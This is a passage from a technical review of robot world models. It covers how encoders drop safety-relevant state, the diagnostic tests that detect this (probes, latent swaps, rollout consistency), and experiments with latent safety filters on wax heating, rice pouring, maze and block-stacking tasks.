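LRC compares the model only with its own encoder. If the encoder keeps the workshop's wall colour and drops everything else, the predictor can copy the colour forward and score 100% at any horizon. The first condition holds, but the second fails because the latent is the same whether the light is on or off. If the latents are exactly constant, the total variation is zero and the score is undefined, but even slight variation in something predictable is enough for a perfect score. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore use LRC together with probes.

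The weighting can hide a missing fact in the same way. If the wall colour accounts for 99% of the variation in the latents and the light for 1%, a predictor can score 99% by getting the colour right and always predicting the average for the light.

A low score isn't always a fault either. When the light comes on at random, no model can predict it, so even the best possible forecast scores 0 on that coordinate. The three test environments were deterministic, so this did not arise.

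### Three artificial faults

The CartPole example with noisy transitions in the first section is one of three tests in which Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave an agent a known fault. The agent planned with the true simulator in place of a learned model, and they added increasing amounts of noise either to the simulator's transitions or to the encoder:

| Fault | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | LRC | Reward |
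|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy transitions, plain state | Perfect | Perfect | Falls | Falls |
| Noisy transitions, mixed state | Poor even without noise | Perfect | Falls | Falls |
| Exact transitions, noisy encoder | Stays high | Stays high | Collapses | Can stay high |

In the first two cases, nonlinear probes did not detect the fault. The linear probe's poor score in the second case came from the mixing, not the noise. In the third case, small errors in the starting latent grew during the rollout, so LRC fell long before the probe scores or the reward did. The planner probably kept working because it observed the cart again after every action. A low LRC therefore signals a problem, but it doesn't show whether the encoder or the predictor is at fault, or whether the agent will fail.

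### What each test detects and misses

| Test | Failure it detects | Failure it misses | Needs the true state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active units, KL per latent | Inactive latents | Ignored latents, omitted variables | No |
| Linear probe | A variable that is missing or hard to read | Ignored latents, reliance on a correlated fact | Yes |
| Nonlinear probe with controls | Omitted variables | Ignored latents, inaccurate predictors | Yes |
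| Swapping or resampling latents | Ignored latents | Omitted variables, wrong responses | Only to target a particular fact |
| Removing directions | A variable that the model does not rely on | Reliance on copies that remain | Usually, to find the directions |
| Varying the action | A predictor that ignores actions | Wrong responses to actions | No |
| Latent rollout consistency | Inaccurate rollouts | Omitted variables, partial collapse | No |
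| Task reward | An agent that fails | Faults for which the controller compensates | No |

When the true state isn't available, researchers can often create labels for one variable, for example by switching the warning light on and off by hand and recording which frames belong to each setting.

### Testing the warning light

Suppose the robot sometimes drives into the arm, and its designers suspect that the world model has lost information about the warning light. They should first check whether the camera captures the light by training a separate network to tell from the recorded images whether it is on, using runs in which the light and the wall colour vary independently. If this network does no better than chance, the camera probably doesn't capture the light, and changing the world model won't help.

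If the network is right 99% of the time, the next step is to probe the model's latents, including any recurrent memory. The light is on half the time, so chance is 50%, and a nonlinear probe that scores 51% suggests the encoder has dropped the light. The designers should then change what the encoder learns from, for example by adding labels for the light or giving the light more weight in the loss. They should also probe an untrained encoder. If that probe scores 80%, training has removed the information.

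A score of 97% suggests that the problem is in the predictor. The designers take two recordings that differ only in the light, swap the latents and the memory that carry it, and compare the forecasts. The probability that the arm sweeps should change from near 0 to near 1. If it stays at 0.5, the predictor is ignoring the light. If it changes in the wrong direction, the predictor uses the light but has learned the wrong rule, which measuring sensitivity alone would not reveal.

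If the forecast responds correctly to the swap, they check longer rollouts. They train a probe to predict the arm's position from latents of real frames, then apply it to the latents forecast 1, 5 and 15 steps ahead, separately for runs with the light on and off. This shows how quickly the forecast of the arm goes wrong. LRC alone could miss this error if the arm accounts for only a small part of the variation in the latents.

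In the last test, the designers give the controller the latents for each setting of the light and see which action it chooses. If the forecasts are right but the robot still drives forward for both settings, the fault is in the controller or the reward, and training the world model further is unlikely to stop the collisions.

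## Safety-relevant state missing from the latent, 2025 and 2026

When a world model loses the warning light, the planner makes worse choices. The loss is more dangerous if the same latents also feed a component meant to stop unsafe actions, such as a latent safety filter. The filter reads the latents and accepts or replaces each action that another controller proposes.

### How the filter works

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) proposed latent safety filters for failures that are easy to recognise in an image but hard to define in equations, such as spilling the contents of an open bag. The filter adds three learned parts to a world model. The first is a failure classifier, ℓ(z), which is trained on images labelled safe or unsafe and outputs a negative number when the latent corresponds to a failure.

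The second part, the safety value V(z), estimates the lowest classifier score the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can from now on:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_a E[V(z′)] }

where z′ is the predicted next latent after action a. Suppose the robot has just jerked the bag upwards. Nothing has spilled yet, so ℓ(z) is 0.8. If the best available action leads to a latent with a value of −0.5, then V(z) is −0.5 and a spill is already unavoidable. If some action leads to a value of 0.6, V(z) is 0.6 and the robot can still prevent the spill. The third part, the fallback policy, chooses the action with the highest value.

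Reinforcement learning trains the value and the fallback policy on the model's rollouts, so the robot doesn't have to cause more spills to learn how to avoid them. The filter allows a proposed action if the safety value stays above a small threshold, and otherwise switches to the fallback. In experiments by Nakamura and colleagues, the filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered policy trained by imitation.

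They also say the method's main limit is that even a perfectly trained filter would only ensure that the robot does its best to avoid failures that its own representation of the world captures.

### Two states with one latent value

If the workshop robot's latents are identical with the warning light on and off, the classifier, the value function and the fallback policy all give the same output in both cases. The filter can then either block every crossing or allow every crossing and let the arm hit the robot half the time. Labelling more images won't help while the encoder stays the same.

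Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian proved in *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) that such a failure can be impossible to detect from latents and actions, even when the model predicts its latents perfectly. In a simplified version of their example, the latent records one quantity, which stays at 0, and omits another, which doubles every second. The true safety value is 1 minus half the omitted quantity, and the system is unsafe when this value is below 0. If the omitted quantity starts at 0, the system stays safe forever. If it starts at 0.1, the system becomes unsafe after about 4.3 seconds. The latents and actions are the same in both runs, so no monitor that reads only these can tell the runs apart.

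The latent for a cart that balances a pole also lacks safety-relevant state if the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and how fast it is changing, because this leaves out the cart's position. Mootz and colleagues simulated two runs with identical latents in which the carts ran off opposite ends of the track, one after 1.8 seconds and the other after 9.0 seconds.

This result requires a hidden quantity that grows without limit and keeps making the system less safe. If the hidden quantity stays within bounds, a safety margin can account for it. Mootz and colleagues measure the necessary margin by the fiber defect, which is the most by which a reachable state can be less safe than a reference state with the same latent. In one example, the latent indicates a safety of 0.5 and the defect is 0.4, so true safety is at least 0.1. Error in the latent model requires a further margin.

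They then trained 60 small encoders for the cart, half of them with an extra loss that required the latent to give the cart's position. This loss reduced the typical position error from 13.9 to 0.6 centimetres and the median estimated defect from 0.80 to 0.03, on a scale where safety is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at its edge. The latent model's error was slightly higher on average with the extra loss, so it could not be used to detect the missing position. However, these encoders received the true state instead of images, and the estimated defects are not guarantees. All but one of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track, so the two groups differed in what the theory could guarantee rather than in how the carts behaved.

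### Wax that overheats out of sight

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested latent filters on a real robot arm. They distinguish an estimation gap, where the observations do not show whether the robot is violating a safety constraint now, from a prediction gap, where the observations show a failure once it has happened but not that one is coming.

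To create an estimation gap, Kim and colleagues had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax had to stay at or below 72°C. A colour (RGB) camera can see wax melting but can't measure its temperature, whereas an infrared camera can. They recorded 180 trajectories of a person using the arm to lift the pan. They trained one Dreamer model on colour images and another on colour and infrared images together, then trained a filter for each. Each filter supervised a controller that simply left the pan on the hotplate.

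The filter with infrared lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The RGB-only filter failed to lift it and prevent overheating in 17 of its 20 trials. It could intervene, but its fallback policy usually left the pan in place.

The RGB-only model's false alarms may explain this. When predicting 16 steps ahead, it wrongly forecast overheating in 14.9% of all samples, against 0.4% for the model with infrared. In one recording of the arm lifting the pan, both models predicted the visual changes, but the RGB-only model also predicted a safety violation. If a model predicts failure whether or not the arm lifts the pan, its predictions give the fallback policy no basis for choosing to lift it.

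The same failure is worse in a simulated version of the task. A vehicle heats up on a hot plate, but the colour image doesn't show that it has burned until it leaves. The RGB-only filter learned to stop the vehicle on the plate, where its classifier would never detect a failure. With infrared, the filter drove the vehicle off the plate before it overheated.

### An information measure for safety labels

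Kim and colleagues wanted to detect an estimation gap before putting a robot in danger. They measured how much an observation X reduces uncertainty about the safety label Y, which is either "safe" or "unsafe". The exact mutual information is hard to compute, so they used a lower bound:

I(X; Y) ≥ H(Y) − H(P, Q)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the observation. H(P, Q) is the cross-entropy of a linear probe, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. Dividing the bound by H(Y) gives a score of 0 for a probe that removes no uncertainty and 1 for one that removes all of it.

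Suppose 10% of frames are unsafe, which is about the share of samples that were unsafe in Kim and colleagues' wax forecasts. H(Y) is then about 0.325 nats. A probe that ignores the image and always gives a 10% chance of danger has a cross-entropy equal to H(Y), so its score is 0. A probe that always answers "safe" would still be right 90% of the time, so accuracy can hide missing safety information.

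The probe results for the wax task were:

| Input | Normalised information | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | 0.221 | 87.0% | 62.6% |
| Infrared | 0.801 | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| Both | 0.853 | 97.9% | 98.8% |

Plain accuracy puts RGB less than 10 percentage points behind infrared. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe frames, already reveals most of the problem. Kim and colleagues note that the information score separates the two cameras more sharply than either kind of accuracy, but the comparison with balanced accuracy depends on the scale. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. If we rescale it so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1, RGB scores 0.25 and infrared 0.97, which is a larger gap than the one in the information score.

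A low score is also ambiguous, because the measure is a lower bound and the probe reads the encoder's output instead of the raw image. The image may lack the information, the encoder may have dropped it, or a linear probe may be unable to read it. For wax, the image probably lacks the information, since a colour image doesn't measure temperature.

### Infrared during training only

Because a robot may not always have an infrared camera, Kim and colleagues trained a third model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct both colour and infrared images from its latents. Reinformed Dreamer uses the same kind of extra training information, but for ordinary tasks rather than safety.

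Like the filter with infrared input, the resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. Its forecasts also improved, with an F1 score (where 1 means no errors) of 0.943, compared with 0.899 for the RGB-only model and 0.986 for the model with infrared input.

The normalised information in the encoder's output was still only 0.15, because training with infrared can't add temperature readings to a colour image. The model seems to have learned that lifting a pan makes overheating less likely. Kim and colleagues could not determine whether the benefit came from better latents or a better predictor.

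The filter trained with infrared but running on colour images timed its interventions poorly, often lifting the pan long before it needed to. When it intervened, the wax's brightness in the infrared image averaged 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.21, against an overheating limit of 0.75. The filter with infrared input intervened at 0.70 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Collecting training data for the colour-image filter also requires an infrared camera.

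### Rice in an opaque bottle

In the prediction-gap experiment, the robot arm tilted an opaque bottle, either empty or full of rice, over a plate. A trial counted as a failure if more than five grains spilled. A colour camera can show spilled rice but not whether the bottle is full. A touch sensor on the robot's finger can help distinguish a full bottle from an empty one.

Kim and colleagues trained one world model on colour images and another on colour and touch, using 650 trajectories, half of them with an empty bottle. The RGB probe had a normalised information score of 0.962, so colour images were almost enough to recognise a spill that had already happened.

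The forecasting results were different. In 50 trials with a full bottle, a policy trained to spill the rice proposed short sequences of actions, called action chunks, and each model predicted the probability that a chunk would cause a spill. The RGB-only model gave a probability below 20% to more than half of the chunks that did cause spills, while the model with touch did so for only one.

Missing information may not be the only reason the model's probabilities are low. A forecaster that can't tell full bottles from empty ones, but has learned that half are full, should predict a roughly 50% chance of a spill when the tilt would certainly empty a full bottle. The true figure may be lower for chunks in which it is unclear when the rice will start to fall, but the model's probabilities still appear too low.

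### Conformal calibration and its cost

Kim and colleagues then adjusted the threshold above which the robot does not pour. Their shield runs the model forward through a proposed chunk of actions and takes the highest predicted probability of a spill. If that probability reaches the threshold, the robot switches to a safe action.

Conformal prediction sets the threshold from the 50 recorded spills, allowing the shield to miss 12% of future ones. The threshold is the sixth-lowest predicted probability among those spills. If a new spill comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 51. The chance that its predicted probability falls below the threshold is therefore at most 6/51, or 11.8%, even if the model is inaccurate.

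The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the RGB-only model, which had given very low probabilities to some real spills. Kim and colleagues then ran 50 new trials for each model with each kind of bottle:

| Model | Poured from full bottle | Poured from empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| RGB only | 14% | 18% |
| RGB and touch | 14% | 60% |

Calibration kept both spill rates for full bottles close to the 12% limit, as intended. But the RGB-only shield refused 82% of harmless pours. It poured almost as rarely from an empty bottle as from a full one, so it prevented spills mainly by refusing to pour. Even the model with touch refused 40% of the harmless pours.

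### What the camera lacks and what the encoder drops

Wax temperature is missing from a colour image, so a better encoder can do little about it. A visible object that the encoder ignores needs a different remedy. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, separate the two cases by writing the path from the true state x to the latent as

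z = E(g(x))

where g is the observation and E is the encoder, the same two steps that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider describe. If g already merges a safe state with an unsafe one, the designer has to add a sensor or make the encoder read a longer history. If only E merges them, a second encoder that reads the same observations can separate them.

### Counting the safe actions a latent puts at risk

The fiber defect is hard to use in practice because it requires the true state and a numerical measure of safety. Mootz and colleagues replace it with the overlap, which they compute by counting recorded actions, each labelled safe or hazardous by its outcome. They group similar latents and actions into cells because two recordings almost never have exactly the same latent. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains at least one hazardous action.

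Suppose the workshop robot has recorded 100 safe actions and 20 hazards, in five cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 8 |
| C | 20 | 2 |
| D | 10 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 10 |

Cells B and C contain both safe actions and hazards, so the overlap is (30 + 20)/100, or 50%. To accept no hazards, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse B, C and E, which also refuses 50 safe actions. Accepting C would reduce the number of refused safe actions to 30 but let through 2 of the 20 hazards.

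The general proof follows the same steps. To accept no recorded hazards, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse every cell containing a recorded hazard. It so refuses at least the safe actions in those cells, and their share is the overlap. A filter that refuses only those cells reaches this minimum.

Suppose a second encoder also records the warning light, which separates 28 of the safe actions in cell B from all 8 hazards. This leaves only 2 safe actions mixed with the hazards in B, so the overlap falls to 22%. Cells A and D have no hazards, so merging them keeps the number of cells at five without changing the overlap.

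The overlap is useful for comparing latents only when the number of cells is equal, because smaller cells reduce the overlap even if the latents stay the same. If every recorded action had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any encoder. The overlap therefore isn't a fixed property of a latent. It also sets no minimum for a filter that can make different decisions within a cell, as most trained classifiers can.

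### Three places to use safety labels

Mootz and colleagues compared three designs in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. The maze contains a randomly placed block. The encoder receives camera images and the ball's position and velocity, but only the images show the block. An action is a hazard if it makes the ball touch the block or a wall, during the action or while braking afterwards. The data came from 3,000 episodes of random actions.

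The first design trains a classifier on the latents of a frozen world model that was trained without the safety labels. The second trains the world model with an additional loss for predicting those labels. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder on the safety labels alone. The same planner proposes actions in all three.

They calibrated each filter to accept 2% of hazards. They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other:

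| Where the labels enter | Overlap | Scene pairs told apart | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on frozen world model | 96–97% | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| World model's training loss | 94–96% | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The frozen world model's latent kept almost no information about the block, although the block was visible in the model's input. Its filter still met the 2% limit on missed hazards overall, because it could avoid most collisions with the walls, but it accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. A filter can therefore meet a conformal limit on the average miss rate while missing one kind of hazard much more often.

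With each filter in place, the planner then tried to reach goals. The shares for goals reached and episodes stopped are for the 109 episodes with a reachable goal, while those for contacts are for all 150 episodes:

| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped by the filter | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Classifier on frozen world model | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
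| World model's training loss | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |
| Full true state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |

With the separate encoder, the filter removed most contacts, and the planner still reached as many goals as it did without a filter. It had more contacts in total than the other two learned designs (7% against 4% and 1%), but those filters avoided contacts partly by stopping the ball before it had gone far.

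The separate encoder ranked first by overlap, as it did in the tests, but the overlap does not explain all the refusals. When Mootz and colleagues trained the same classifier on the full true state, it still refused 25.9% of safe actions, close to the 30.2% for the frozen world model and well above the 16.1% for the separate encoder. Many refusals must therefore result from how well each classifier learned, not from missing information. The separate encoder's advantage also depends on the calibration level, and it disappeared when the researchers allowed the filters to miss 20% of hazards.

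The comparison also does not isolate the effect of where the labels enter, because the separate encoder was a convolutional network while the other two designs used a transformer. Adding labels to the world model's training achieved little here, but Mootz and colleagues tried only one weight for that loss and trained the model once. In the cart experiment, an extra loss with ten times the weight made the encoders keep the missing position, although that loss used exact positions instead of yes-or-no labels. A larger weight might have improved the second design in the maze too.

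### Unfamiliar situations

A safety filter can also fail when the latents keep every relevant fact, because the world model's training data may not cover what happens next. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car whose world model was trained without data from one dangerous area. The model predicted that a car entering the area would jump to a safe place elsewhere, so the filter would treat driving into the danger as safe.

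Their remedy is to treat unfamiliar predictions as failures. They train several small networks to predict the next latent and measure how much the networks disagree, a quantity u. The classifier score in the safety value then becomes

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where ε is a threshold and κ a positive scale. The score is negative if the latent corresponds to a known failure or if the disagreement exceeds ε. The fallback policy therefore learns to avoid both.

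In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without making the top one fall. The results from 1,000 starting positions were:

| Filter | Success without failure | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Uncertainty-aware filter | 72% | 20% | 8% |

Seo and colleagues also tested the filter on a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players remove blocks from a tower. They replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse, and the uncertainty-aware filter prevented more collapses than the ordinary one.

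This method does not solve the problem of an omitted variable. If the latents leave out the warning light, each network can learn that the arm sweeps half the time. Their predictions about the arm are then uncertain, but they agree. Seo and colleagues' measure subtracts this shared uncertainty so that ordinary randomness doesn't make the filter too cautious. A familiar-looking scene with a hidden hazard can therefore pass the test.

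The networks can also agree on a wrong forecast, as Seo and colleagues acknowledge. Berger and colleagues found that disagreement in RSSMs can stay low while errors grow during a rollout. Seo and colleagues had only familiar data to calibrate ε with, so their conformal guarantee limits false alarms but not how many unfamiliar dangers the filter misses.

### How strong the evidence is

The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 163 works and distinguishes evidence about a model's predictions, its plans, the resulting behaviour, and sustained operation. Its evidence on compression comes mainly from studies of visual distractions, which show that irrelevant but predictable backgrounds can make world-model agents perform worse. The survey treats these studies as direct evidence that training a representation can conflict with the needs of control. But a lower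 task score is not a safety violation, and the survey concludes that the studies don't establish which latent features encode a physical hazard in an unconstrained setting.

The wax and rice experiments come closer to real harm, because Kim and colleagues measured whether wax overheated and rice spilled. However, the colour camera never captured the temperature or the bottle's contents, so these experiments are better evidence about missing observations than about compression. The maze provides the clearest evidence that compression itself can lose a hazard, since the block was in the images but not in the latents. But the maze is a single simulated environment, and Mootz and colleagues did only one training run of the world model that lost the block.

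These experiments do not measure how often deployed robots lose safety-relevant information. Kim and colleagues chose tasks in which they could control exactly what each sensor revealed, and they warn that such gaps are harder to identify in complex environments. Computing either the information score or the overlap also requires safety labels. In the wax task those labels came from the infrared camera, so a team with only a colour camera could not have produced them the same way.
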